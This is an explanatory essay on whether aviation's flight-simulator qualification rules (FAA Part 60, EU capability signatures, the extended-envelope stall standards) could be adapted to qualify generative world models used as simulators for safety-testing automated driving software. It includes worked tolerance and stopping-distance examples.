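# Qualifying generative world models as simulators for testing automated vehicles: what aviation's flight-simulator rules offer and where they fail

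## What is a learned world model, and why would its use in safety testing need approval?

A learned world model for driving is a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic to generate what a vehicle's sensors would record next. Given the scene so far and the vehicle's actions, it produces camera images and, in some models, lidar readings (laser measurements of distance). Developers of automated vehicles now use these models as simulators. They connect their driving software to the model, let the software drive through the generated world and note whether the simulated vehicle crashes.

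Aviation authorities approve flight simulators for stated uses after comparing them with recorded data from the real aircraft. This practice is harder to apply to world models because much of what they generate never happened, so there is no recording to compare it with.

### Why developers simulate at all

The obvious way to find out whether an automated vehicle is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. The trouble is how many miles that takes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, did the sum. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is R to the power n. A run of n miles without a death then supports the claim "at least as safe as R" with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which rearranges to

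n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula, showing with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would mean driving until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a nearly identical human rate of 1.10, which lowers the 275 million miles to about 272 million.

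One company has now driven roughly that far. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), and its own analysis found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. Road miles can therefore provide enough evidence about injuries, but not yet about deaths. In March 2026, at 220.6 million miles, Waymo said that it did not yet have the mileage for statistics on fatal crashes alone. The company also pools miles from different software versions, since separating them would weaken the statistics. It gathered these miles after putting the cars into service, whereas a developer deciding whether new software is safe to release has no such record for that software.

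Testers also cannot stage the dangerous events with real people, such as a child running out from behind a van. A cheaper option is to replay recordings to the software and compare its plans with what the human driver did. But the software's plans cannot change the recording, so a slight steering error never grows into a drift across the lane. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a world model for driving simulation, gives this as a reason for closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it meets next.

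### Three kinds of simulator

Engineered simulators are the oldest kind. Programmers write equations for the tyres, brakes and sensors, and scripts for the other traffic. The result often looks like a video game, but engineers can check any part of it against physics or measurements. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that such a simulator still departs from reality, but by an amount that engineers can measure and report.

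A reconstruction-based simulator starts from one recorded drive. Software fits a three-dimensional scene to the recording, for instance as a cloud of small coloured blobs (3D Gaussian splatting), and renders that scene from viewpoints near the original route. The images look real, and testers can compare them with the recording. But the recording doesn't show areas hidden from the cameras, such as the space behind a parked van. Waymo notes that the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route.

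A fully generative world model has no stored scene, so it can generate whatever a new route requires, but for the same reason there is nothing to check its output against. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, stresses that the model samples from patterns it has learned in video and does not solve equations of motion. The survey lists the errors that can result: objects appear or vanish without cause, the geometry of a scene drifts over a long run, and the same action has different visible effects at different times.

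Developers also mix these approaches. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which tests driving models on real vehicles and in simulation, a world model generates the camera view while the other road users follow their recorded paths. A generated car may therefore look convincing but never brake in response to the vehicle being tested. For this reason, it is useful to ask which parts of any "generative" simulator are learned.

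### One closed-loop test, step by step

Waymo announced its Waymo World Model in February 2026. The company built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo says the general video training lets the model simulate things its fleet has never encountered. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant and the Golden Gate Bridge under snow. Engineers can control the simulation with driving inputs, the layout of the road and its traffic, or plain-language prompts. The announcement includes many videos but does not give any accuracy figures.

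One of its examples shows the Waymo Driver, the company's driving software, evading a car coming the wrong way. The simulation follows a real event at first, then switches to generated camera and lidar images. Waymo does not describe the cycle behind this simulation, but other developers have published theirs. Their accounts suggest that a test like this runs roughly as follows.

1. The tester picks a starting scene: a stretch of real sensor data that ends just before the moment of interest. In *Beyond the Benchmark* each simulation begins 1.2 seconds before the event.
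2. The driving software receives these frames and plans a path for the next short interval.
3. The simulator turns the plan into numbers that the world model accepts. For Russell, Hu and colleagues, in *GAIA-2*, a world model from the British company Wayve, these are the car's speed and the curvature of its path. ZYT-World uses small changes of position and heading.
4. The world model generates the next sensor frames. GAIA-2 starts from random noise in a compressed version of the video and removes the noise bit by bit, guided by the earlier frames and the action, until it has a continuation that fits both.
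5. The driving software receives the generated frames and plans again. In *Beyond the Benchmark* it does so every 16 frames, or about every half second.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the scene ends. The whole generated sequence is one rollout, and the verdict is its result for the driving software, such as collision or no collision.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, writes the world model's part in this as a conditional probability:

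p(oₜ₊₁ | o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ, c)

Here o stands for the observations (the sensor frames), a for the vehicle's actions, and c for anything else the tester specifies, such as rain. The expression is the model's probability distribution over possible futures, and a rollout is one sample from it.

The model starts by continuing from real frames, but after a few rounds it is continuing from frames it generated itself, so an early mistake becomes part of the history on which all later frames depend. The driving software is now acting on generated images too. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes another driving world model, identifies the steady drift of both components away from the recorded drive as a central challenge of closed-loop use, and therefore adapts its model to working from its own output.

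Like Waymo, the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi feeds generated scenes to its own driving software for closed-loop testing (*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, 2026). The chip company NVIDIA has built a generative simulator, OmniDreams, for the same purpose.

### Whose error is it?

A simulator goes through three steps before it is relied on. In verification, engineers check that the simulator does what its designers specified, for example that the code for a braking car computes the braking equation correctly. In validation, they compare its output with real measurements, called reference data, to see whether it matches reality closely enough for a particular use. Qualification is the formal finding, by someone with the authority to make it, that the simulator is good enough for that use. Oefinger and colleagues call this last step accreditation. The stated use matters because a simulator that works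 well for lane-keeping in daylight may be worthless for emergency braking at night, however realistic it is in general.

Verification can establish very little about a world model, so its assessment depends almost entirely on validation. GAIA-2, for example, has 8.4 billion learned parameters and was trained to match recorded video. Engineers can confirm that the network runs as designed, but it contains no braking equation to check.

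Validation concerns the simulator's errors, which testers have to separate from those of the system under test, the driving software. Either could cause a collision in a simulated drive. *Beyond the Benchmark* reports two checks meant to show that the simulation was not causing the failures. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a different test, in which the developers kept the driving software, traffic, physics and starting state fixed and changed only the source of the sensor images, from a reconstruction-based simulator to the generative one. Any systematic change in the results then comes from the images. This is a good way to measure how much two simulators disagree, but it can't show which one is right.

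In an invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. Under full braking the car slows by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs about 19 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. Version A of the driving software brakes after half a second and stops after 26 metres. Version B brakes after a full second and would need 34 metres to stop, so on a real road it would hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

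Both versions could now be tested in a world model that renders the street convincingly but gets the motion wrong. If the generated scene moves 20% too little for each metre the car travels, Version B appears to stop after 27 metres, with 3 to spare, and the test reports no collision. This false pass becomes a false fail for Version A if the scene moves 20% too much, because the car then appears to need 31.5 metres and the test reports a collision that would not have happened in reality. Every individual frame could look normal in both cases, because the fault is in action-following, the degree to which the generated world moves as the commanded driving action requires. Researchers have begun to measure action-following in real driving models.

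A false fail wastes engineers' time and may lead them to change software that was fine, while a false pass puts version B on the road. The total number of collisions may not reveal these errors. If the simulator wrongly failed version A and wrongly passed version B, it would still report the correct rate of one collision in two tests.

An engineered simulator keeps the positions of objects such as pedestrians in memory, where testers can look them up. Wang and colleagues checked 163 papers on world models of all kinds, not just those for driving, and found that only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or physical quantities while the model runs. With the rest, testers have to infer positions from the generated output or keep a separate record of them, which may not match the images.

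### A learned simulator judging learned software

Safety testing by simulation has traditionally used a trusted simulator to examine untrusted software. Oefinger and colleagues argue that a generative world model reverses this, because the simulator is itself a learned product whose accuracy nobody has established. A tester can partly measure that accuracy by starting the model from a recorded drive, feeding it the real driver's actions and comparing the outcome with the rest of the recording. Oefinger and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they call the model's distance from reality immeasurable. But this test covers only what the driver actually did, and the safety question is usually what would have happened otherwise.

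Most driving data come from people driving normally, so they include many gentle stops but very few violent swerves at speed. The model's predictions can be trusted only for combinations of scene and action that the data cover. In an emergency, the driving software under test may well choose actions that human drivers rarely took, and the model will still generate a smooth, plausible video.

The simulator and the driving software may also share blind spots. Waymo wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its Driver, its Simulator and its Critic, the system that evaluates the driving, all derive from one underlying model, and presented this as a strength. It may be a strength for development, but in testing, an error in the shared model could appear in all three systems, and no disagreement between them would reveal it. As a safeguard, a separate onboard layer checks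 the paths that the Driver proposes. Waymo also acknowledges that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter on the road.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of such systems, objected in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo answered with its safety record. That record is impressive, but it is evidence about the cars and about conditions they have often met, and it is little help in judging whether a simulated test of a rare event gives the correct result. The videos of February 2026 included a flooded suburban street. In May, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road. The column has no evidence that simulation was at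 fault and warns against treating such recalls as simply a defect of world models, but a developer that can generate a flood may still not know whether its software can cope with one.

Axios notes that regulators may one day use simulated driving tests to decide whether a vehicle is safe to deploy. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving company Waabi, told Axios that proving a simulator is realistic should be a prerequisite. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, is much more critical of the practice. She said in the same article that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that not enough testing is being done.

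## How does an aviation authority decide that a flight simulator is good enough?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares a flight simulator with recordings of the real aircraft, has pilots fly it, and then lists the training tasks for which an airline may use it. The procedure is in Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) created Part 60. The version in force on 10 July 2026 appears under the same title in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations.

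Part 60 covers several kinds of training device. The most elaborate is the full flight simulator, which reproduces the cockpit of one aircraft type, shows the pilots a view through the windows and moves on a platform.

### The application and the reference data

Suppose an airline has bought a full flight simulator of a twin-engine jet. The airline becomes the simulator's sponsor, responsible to the FAA for it. It must hold an FAA certificate, use the simulator in an approved training programme and have a quality management system for finding and correcting faults. It then asks the FAA to evaluate the simulator at a particular level, from A (the lowest) to D (the highest).

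Before the evaluation, a pilot qualified on the real jet flies every task relevant to that level in the simulator. A named manager at the airline signs a statement that the simulator handles like the aircraft within its normal operating range, and that its systems and cockpit match the aircraft's.

The airline must also supply reference data, which the FAA calls validation data. Section 60.13 in the eCFR requires these to include the aircraft manufacturer's flight-test data. Flight tests by anyone else count only if the testers followed a proper plan. Predictions and engineering simulations can fill gaps if the FAA accepts them, and the agency can demand more flight testing if the data are insufficient.

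A flight recording can help qualify a simulator only if someone can recreate the flight in it. The FAA therefore requires the flight-test plan to set out, for each manoeuvre, the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the starting conditions, and the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Suppliers must present the data "without alteration, adjustments, or bias", although they may correct a known calibration error if they explain how. The agency says that inexperienced suppliers often send irrelevant or badly labelled data, and that it has had to refuse some submissions for this reason. It decides case by case whether to accept data from an aircraft's ordinary flight recorders. This is a problem for developers of automated vehicles, whose recordings come mostly from routine driving.

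The airline submits a validation data roadmap to show where all these data will come from. The roadmap is a table that lists, for every required test, the source of the reference data and the engine and avionics versions for which they are valid. It must also explain anything missing. The FAA wants the roadmap before the airline prepares its test results, and has the final say on which data are acceptable.

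The roadmap is useful because it shows where flight data may be missing before anyone switches on the simulator. Engines are a good example. Manufacturers fly most of their tests with one "baseline" engine. If the airline's jets have the same type of engine but with at least 5% more thrust than any version already flight-tested, the airline generally needs new flight data for selected tests, unless flight tests have confirmed that the extra thrust does not change how the aircraft flies.

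The FAA is stricter when the reference data come from the manufacturer's engineering simulator instead of a flight. The tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a pass, shrinks to about 40% of its usual size, so ±3 knots of airspeed becomes ±1.2 knots. The tolerance is tighter even though the reference is less trustworthy, because both simulators use the same mathematical models and their results should be nearly identical. A match shows that the simulator's builder installed the models correctly, but not that the models are right, so the FAA also requires the engineering simulator to start from models that the manufacturer has fully validated in flight. NVIDIA's comparison of two driving simulators has the same limitation.

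Airlines must train pilots before a new aircraft's first delivery, so they need simulators before the manufacturer has finished its flight tests. The FAA can grant these simulators an interim qualification based on predictions that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of flights. This qualification normally ends after two years. Full stalls are a harder case because the flight tests may be too dangerous to complete at all.

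### The Qualification Test Guide

The airline collects its evidence in a document called the Qualification Test Guide, which has an entry for each objective test, meaning a test with a measured result. Each entry gives the starting conditions, instructions for running the test, the tolerance, the reference data and the simulator's result, plotted so that an evaluator can easily compare the two. If the airline ran the tests at the simulator manufacturer's factory, it must repeat at least a third of them where the training will take place.

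The FAA lists the tests and tolerances in Table A2A. The values below come from *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a consolidated edition that the FAA provides for reference only. The FAA has since amended Part 60, for example to change which of its offices is responsible and to mention powered-lift aircraft. The test numbering is unchanged in the current code, but an applicant would have to check each value against the current table.

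| Test | Quantity compared | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off, up to a height of at least 200 feet | Airspeed | ±3 knots |
| | Pitch (how far the nose points up or down) | ±1.5° |
| | Height | ±20 feet |
| Engine acceleration, from idle to go-around power | Delay between moving the throttle and the engine's initial response | ±10% or ±0.25 seconds |
| Small pitch correction on the approach to landing | Pitch rate, throughout the manoeuvre | ±0.15° per second or ±20% of the peak rate |
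| Roll response | Roll rate | ±2° per second or ±10% |
| Braking on a dry runway without reverse thrust, for stops of up to 4,000 feet | Stopping distance | ±200 feet or ±10%, whichever is smaller |

Where the table gives two values, the airline may use the looser one unless the entry specifies otherwise, as it does for braking.

### One comparison, worked through

Pilots descending towards the runway often make small pitch corrections, nudging the nose slightly up or down, and the FAA wants the simulator to respond as the aircraft does. The test for this runs from 5 seconds before the control input until at least 5 seconds after it. The simulator starts in the same condition as the aircraft did, receives the same input, and records how fast its nose rises.

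In this invented example, the aircraft's pitch rate peaked at 1.5° per second. Twenty per cent of that is 0.3° per second, which is looser than 0.15° per second, so the simulator's pitch rate must stay within 0.3° per second of the aircraft's at every moment. All rates in the table are in degrees per second.

| Seconds after the input | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
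| Aircraft | 0 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Simulator 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Simulator 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Simulator 1 passes because its response, though a little sluggish, never differs from the aircraft's by more than 0.2. Simulator 2 reproduces the aircraft's response perfectly, but a quarter of a second late. It would have passed a test of the peak alone, because its peak is exactly right. It fails because one second after the input, when the rate is changing fast, its rate differs from the aircraft's by 0.35.

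However, the test would not catch every delay. The aircraft's pitch rate climbs by at most 1.4° per second each second, so a delay of d seconds produces an error of at most 1.4 × d, which stays within the limit of 0.3° per second for delays up to about 0.21 seconds. A simulator that responds a fifth of a second late would therefore pass, but a pilot making a correction every two seconds would get each response a tenth of a cycle late and might start to overshoot.

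In a separate test, the FAA measures the delay from a movement of the controls, through the simulator's computers, to the reaction of the instruments, the platform and the view outside. Where the aircraft's own systems contribute to the delay, testers subtract that part and apply the limit to the rest. The eCFR text also allows for some variation between measurements, because an input can arrive just before or just after an update. In a simulator that updates 60 times a second, two results may differ by up to 16.67 milliseconds without either being a failure.

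A driving simulator needs the same kind of check. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in a fifth of a second, and that distance could easily determine whether it hits a pedestrian.

### Where judgement comes in

The FAA gives its evaluators some discretion in applying these tolerances. A simulator fails a test when its results "clearly fall outside" the tolerance. If part of a trace is difficult or impossible to match, the airline can justify the difference by showing how related quantities behaved. Evaluators can also repeat a test or qualify the simulator at a lower level. For instance, a simulator that misses the sound tolerances for Level D could still qualify at Level C.

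The FAA does not accept a simulator tuned so that its mathematical model is correct only at the tested points. The rule matters because a few dozen tests cannot cover every combination of speed, weight and control input. The method works only if a match at the tested points is evidence about the points in between. That is a reasonable assumption for an aircraft, because the same equations of motion apply throughout and engineers can inspect them. A world model has no such equations to inspect, so engineers can check the points in between only by running more tests.

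FAA pilots also fly the simulator themselves to check that it can perform each required task and keeps working properly throughout a typical session. In the regular re-examinations, which normally take about four hours, this flying takes up roughly two thirds of the time and the measured tests take up the rest.

An experienced pilot is a good judge of a flight simulator because pilots are its users. A driving world model produces images for driving software, which may rely on details that a person would never notice, so the judgment of human drivers who find a scene convincing would be much weaker evidence that the model is good enough.

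### What each level allows

If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification, which lists the aircraft and its configuration, the simulator's qualification level, the tasks it is qualified for, and any exclusions. The test guide, updated with the results, becomes the Master Qualification Test Guide, and the FAA and the airline compare all later tests against it.

The table shows what pilots may do in a simulator at each level and what its builder must provide. The tasks come from the eCFR, and the equipment and sound requirements come from the 2016 FAA edition.

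| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep turns and precision instrument approaches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal take-offs and landings | No | Only for continuing training | Yes | Yes |
| Full stalls | No | No | If specifically qualified | If specifically qualified |
| Minimum field of view for each pilot | 45° by 30° | 45° by 30° | 176° by 36° | 176° by 36° |
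| Comparison of cockpit sound with the aircraft | No | No | No | Yes |

The tasks allowed at each simulator level mostly make sense. Near the ground, air flows differently around the wings, a change known as ground effect, and the pilot depends heavily on the view outside. A Level A simulator does not have to reproduce ground effect, and pilots get no credit for landings in it. They can still use it to practise an engine shutdown or an instrument approach.

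After a simulator receives its Statement of Qualification, a separate FAA official or office, the Training Program Approval Authority, must still approve its use in a particular course before training can start. Qualification establishes that the simulator is accurate enough for certain tasks, while the second approval establishes that the course uses it properly. An approval process for driving simulators should probably keep these decisions separate too, since a developer could easily run a badly chosen set of tests on an accurate simulator.

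### Staying qualified

A simulator needs regular checks to stay qualified. Under section 60.19, the airline must run all the appropriate objective tests every year, spread over at least four inspections, and may only train pilots in a simulator that has had a functional check in the previous 24 hours. The FAA normally re-evaluates the simulator every 12 months, or at intervals of up to 36 months if the airline's quality system justifies it, and can also inspect it without notice. At each scheduled visit, the evaluators choose about 8 to 15 of the objective tests and look for any change since the first evaluation.

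If a component breaks, the airline may not use the simulator for any task that needs that component, and normally has 30 days to repair it. Pilots can keep practising other tasks in the meantime because the FAA qualified the simulator task by task.

Under Section 60.23, modifications include any hardware or software change that is meant to affect how the simulated aircraft moves, or that alters the simulator's performance or handling, including its motion and visual systems. The airline must describe the change and its expected effects to the FAA, and all applicable objective tests must give acceptable results before training resumes. The airline can then use the modified simulator after 21 days if the FAA has not objected, or sooner if both FAA offices approve, unless the FAA requires a further evaluation.

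This procedure assumes that engineers can tell which tests a change might affect. They usually can when the change is a new engine model or a new projector, but retraining a world model may alter all of its behaviour.

Under section 60.27, a simulator loses its qualification automatically in four situations:

- The airline stops using it for training and does not obtain a yearly statement from a pilot that it still flies like the aircraft.
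- The airline misses the required inspections.
- The airline moves it to another location, "regardless of distance".
- The master test guide goes missing and the airline does not replace it within 30 days.

In each of these cases, the simulator loses its qualification because the evidence for its accuracy is out of date or missing, even if nobody has shown that it has become less accurate. To restore the qualification, the airline has to pass a full or partial evaluation, unless the FAA decides that none is necessary.

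The FAA can also withdraw qualification from a simulator that no longer meets the standards. It gives the airline at least seven days to respond, and the withdrawal normally takes effect at least 30 days after the FAA's decision. In an emergency, the FAA can act immediately.

### From four levels to fourteen features

A single letter is a crude way to describe a simulator. Two devices may both fall short of Level D, one because of its sound and the other because of its handling near the ground, but neither shortcoming necessarily matters to a pilot practising electrical failures.

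The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes a manual on qualifying simulators, Doc 9625. The manual recommends judging a simulator by how faithfully each of its features represents the aircraft. The European Union is now adopting this approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), most of which applies from 30 April 2028, introduces a "capability signature" that rates each of 14 features as none, generic, representative or specific, with "specific" the highest.

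A conversion table in the regulation gives the equivalent ratings for existing types of aeroplane simulator. These are five of the features:

| Existing device | Cockpit layout | Handling in flight, away from the ground | Sound | Motion | View outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight training device, level 2 | Specific | Generic | Generic | None | None |
| Equivalent of Level B | Specific | Representative | Generic | Representative | Generic |
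| Level C | Specific | Specific | Representative | Specific | Representative |
| Level D | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafted the change, calls the accompanying training method "task-to-tool" in its *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements*. A training organisation works out which features a task requires, then chooses a device with high enough ratings for those features. Practising a cockpit procedure might require an exact cockpit but no motion. The new certification specifications and guidance came with EASA's *ED Decision 2026/006/R* (2026). The method is optional. According to AFM's *EASA’s 2028 FSTD Rules Create New Course-Design Options for ATOs* (2026), it could move some training from full flight simulators to other devices, but training organisations will have to give evidence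 for their choice.

The new system will take a while to show its full value, because the owner of an older simulator can often obtain an "assigned" signature by converting the simulator's existing level, without a new evaluation under the new specifications. For those devices, the 14 ratings add little information to the old level.

Still, this pattern suits driving world models better than the American levels do. A world model might produce excellent camera images, mediocre lidar data and pedestrians who never react to the car. An overall grade would hide these differences. With separate ratings, an authority could accept the model for testing whether the software recognises road signs but reject it for testing emergency braking.

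### Does meeting the tolerances make a simulator useful?

The eCFR allows tolerances because mathematical models and reference data "are often inexact". That justifies some difference between the simulator and the aircraft, but it does not explain why the limit for airspeed should be 3 knots rather than 2 or 6, and it has nothing to do with how much pilots learn. An airline that meets the tolerance has shown that its simulator resembles the aircraft, and the FAA infers from this that the simulator will be good for training.

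The inference is plausible because pilots are unlikely to learn the wrong response from a simulator that responds to the controls as the aircraft does. But a simulator could exceed a tolerance without harming training, or meet every tolerance and still lack something pilots need.

The FAA describes the feeling of movement as "essential" in helping the pilot to control the aircraft, particularly when something disturbs it. Yet in the FAA's 2016 table, the airline or the simulator's manufacturer sets the tolerance for several of the main motion tests. The FAA does set a limit of ±0.05 g for repeatability, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but this only checks that the platform still moves as it did when the FAA first qualified it. A simulator could therefore pass this test every year while giving pilots the same misleading sensation.

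It is hard to write a tolerance for a simulator's motion because the motion is a compromise. A platform bolted to the floor cannot accelerate forwards for half a minute like an aircraft on a runway. Instead, it gives a brief push and then tilts backwards, so that the pilots' weight presses them into their seats. The aircraft does not make this tilting movement, so engineers have to balance the sensation of acceleration against the sensation of tilting.

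A transfer experiment is the direct way to find out whether motion helps. Researchers train one group of pilots with the motion platform on and another with it off, then compare how well the two groups fly the real aircraft or, where that is too dangerous, a simulator with full motion. Researchers have long disagreed about how much motion adds, and the regulations cite no experiments that would settle the question.

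Such experiments need a lot of pilots. Suppose that 90% of one group and 80% of the other pass the final check, a difference that any airline would care about. The usual formula for the number of pilots in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and the numbers in the first bracket give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8, n is 196, so the experiment needs almost 400 pilots to test one feature of one simulator. A smaller experiment that finds no difference may simply have been too small to detect one. It is much cheaper to compare traces, which may be part of the reason why regulators rely on them.

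Another weakness of comparing traces is that in many of the tests, the simulator receives a recorded or standard input and nobody corrects the result. A pilot constantly reacts to what the aircraft does, so a small error in the simulator changes the next input, which changes the next response. Helicopters are especially difficult because many are unstable in the hover and need continual small corrections. A helicopter simulator could match every recorded trace and still require a different technique from the one pilots use in the real aircraft. This is one reason the FAA also has pilots fly the simulator.

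The European method has the same problem. Matching tasks with devices requires knowing which features each task needs, which is what transfer experiments are supposed to determine.

### Training pilots is not the same as proving a vehicle safe

The biggest difficulty in applying Part 60 to automated vehicles is its purpose. Section 60.1 covers simulators used to train and evaluate flight crews and to give them flight experience, not simulators used to show that an aircraft is safe. Manufacturers do use engineering simulators to support aircraft certification, but Part 60 qualification does not authorise that use.

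By the time the FAA gives a simulator its ordinary, full qualification, the manufacturer has flown the aircraft through a long test programme, and the simulator is checked largely against data from those flights. A developer of automated vehicles wants to use the simulator to find out whether a vehicle is safe before it has driven many miles. It is fairly easy to measure the vehicle's steering and brakes in advance, but hard to measure how other drivers and pedestrians would respond to it in a rare emergency.

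Flight-simulator rules offer little guidance on simulating other road users. For Levels C and D, the FAA table requires the visual system to show at least 16 moving objects at once. This requirement tests how many objects the system can draw, with no accompanying tolerance for how realistically they behave. That hardly matters in aviation, because most training tasks concern a crew and its own aircraft, but an unrealistic pedestrian could invalidate an entire test of an automated vehicle.

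The closest parallel to a safety test of driving software is the pilot check, in which airlines use a simulator to decide whether a pilot is competent. A wrong verdict could put a bad pilot in a cockpit. But an examiner watches the session and can disregard a failure that the simulator obviously caused, and a human pilot's abilities carry over from one situation to another in fairly familiar ways. Driving software may go through thousands of simulated tests with nobody watching, and a small fault in the images could affect it in ways no examiner would expect.

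The tolerances would also need rethinking. The braking test in Table A2A allows an error of up to 200 feet (61 metres) in a stop of 2,000 feet or more. That may be adequate for training a pilot to stop on a runway, but it is about twice the distance to the pedestrian in the earlier example, who stepped out 30 metres ahead of the car.

A percentage works better. In that example, Version A of the driving software needed about 26 metres to stop and Version B about 34. If the simulator's stopping distances were wrong by no more than 10%, it would still correctly pass Version A and fail Version B. But suppose a Version C needs 31 metres and would just hit the pedestrian on a real road. A simulator that made its stopping distance 10% too short would show it stopping safely after 28 metres.

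The same tolerance is therefore good enough for Versions A and B but too loose for Version C. Aviation authorities can set a fixed tolerance for each manoeuvre because they are checking whether the simulator resembles the aircraft. A safety test is meant to show whether the vehicle collides, so the acceptable error depends on how close the vehicle comes to colliding. Near misses allow the least error, and they are the tests that developers most need to get right.

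## What has aerospace done where test data ran out?

A driving simulator needs to be most accurate in near misses, which are also the events with the fewest recordings. Aviation has a similar problem with stalls. Test pilots cannot safely take an airliner through every kind of stall, yet since March 2019 US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall. The FAA therefore had to decide how far a simulator may go beyond its flight data and what should replace the missing measurements.

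### Two accidents linked to simulator training

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The airflow separates from the upper surface and the wing loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, even though the aircraft is already falling.

In 1996 the pilot of an Airborne Express DC-8 held the controls back during a stall, and the aircraft crashed at Narrows, Virginia. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2014), a proposal for new simulator rules, links the mistake to training. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, the airline's simulator did not reproduce the stall break, the sudden drop of the nose, so the crew could not practise responding to it. They were most likely surprised when the real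 DC-8 pitched down and rolled.

American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001 after the first officer's excessive control inputs broke the aircraft's structure. The airline had used a simulator to train its pilots to recover from wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. The simulator suppressed the effect of the pilots' controls so that they would end up in a steep roll. It also encouraged them to use the rudder without showing how quickly this would build up a sideways load on the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that the exercise may have contributed to the accident.

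The FAA's tests at the time would have done little to reveal either fault. For stalls, they checked the speeds at which the warning, the shaking and the stall began, but hardly examined how the aircraft behaved afterwards. This was reasonable as long as training ended at the first warning. In 2010 an industry working group advised against using existing simulators to train pilots in or beyond a stall without further testing. The same year, Congress passed a law requiring airlines to provide stall training.

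The final rule, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), followed about 675 comments from airlines, manufacturers and others. It covers full stalls, icing, gusting crosswinds, bounced landings and upsets. In an upset, an aircraft unintentionally reaches an extreme attitude or an unsuitable speed. The FAA estimated that modifying existing simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million.

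### Why the data run out at the stall

Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, told the FAA that safety equipment can spoil the data from a hazardous stall test. Engineers fit the aircraft with a safety device, such as a tail parachute, before the test. If the crew has to use the parachute, it changes how the aircraft recovers, so the recording no longer shows what the simulator needs to reproduce.

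Even a clean recording of a stall has limited value, because an aircraft may behave differently from one stall to the next. Small differences in the starting conditions, or in the wear and adjustment of the control surfaces, can change which way it rolls. A simulator that matched one recorded stall exactly could therefore match another poorly.

Calculation also gets harder. The FAA notes that most simulator models assume a roughly straight-line relationship between the points that engineers have checked. In an invented example, a wing's lift coefficient, a measure of lift that does not depend on speed, is 0.6 at an angle of attack of 4°, 1.0 at 8° and 1.4 at 12°. A straight line through all three points rises by 0.1 per degree and predicts 2.0 at 18°. But this wing stalls at 15°, and by 18° the true value has fallen to 1.2, so the prediction is two thirds too high.

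### How far must the model go?

The FAA requires the stall model to remain valid to at least 10° beyond the angle of attack at which the pilot should recognise the stall. Attachment 7 to Appendix A of Part 60 lists the signs that define this point. For example, the aircraft may shake hard enough to deter the pilot from pulling back further, or its nose may drop in a way the pilot cannot readily stop. In some aircraft the sign is the activation of a stick pusher, a device that automatically moves the controls forward.

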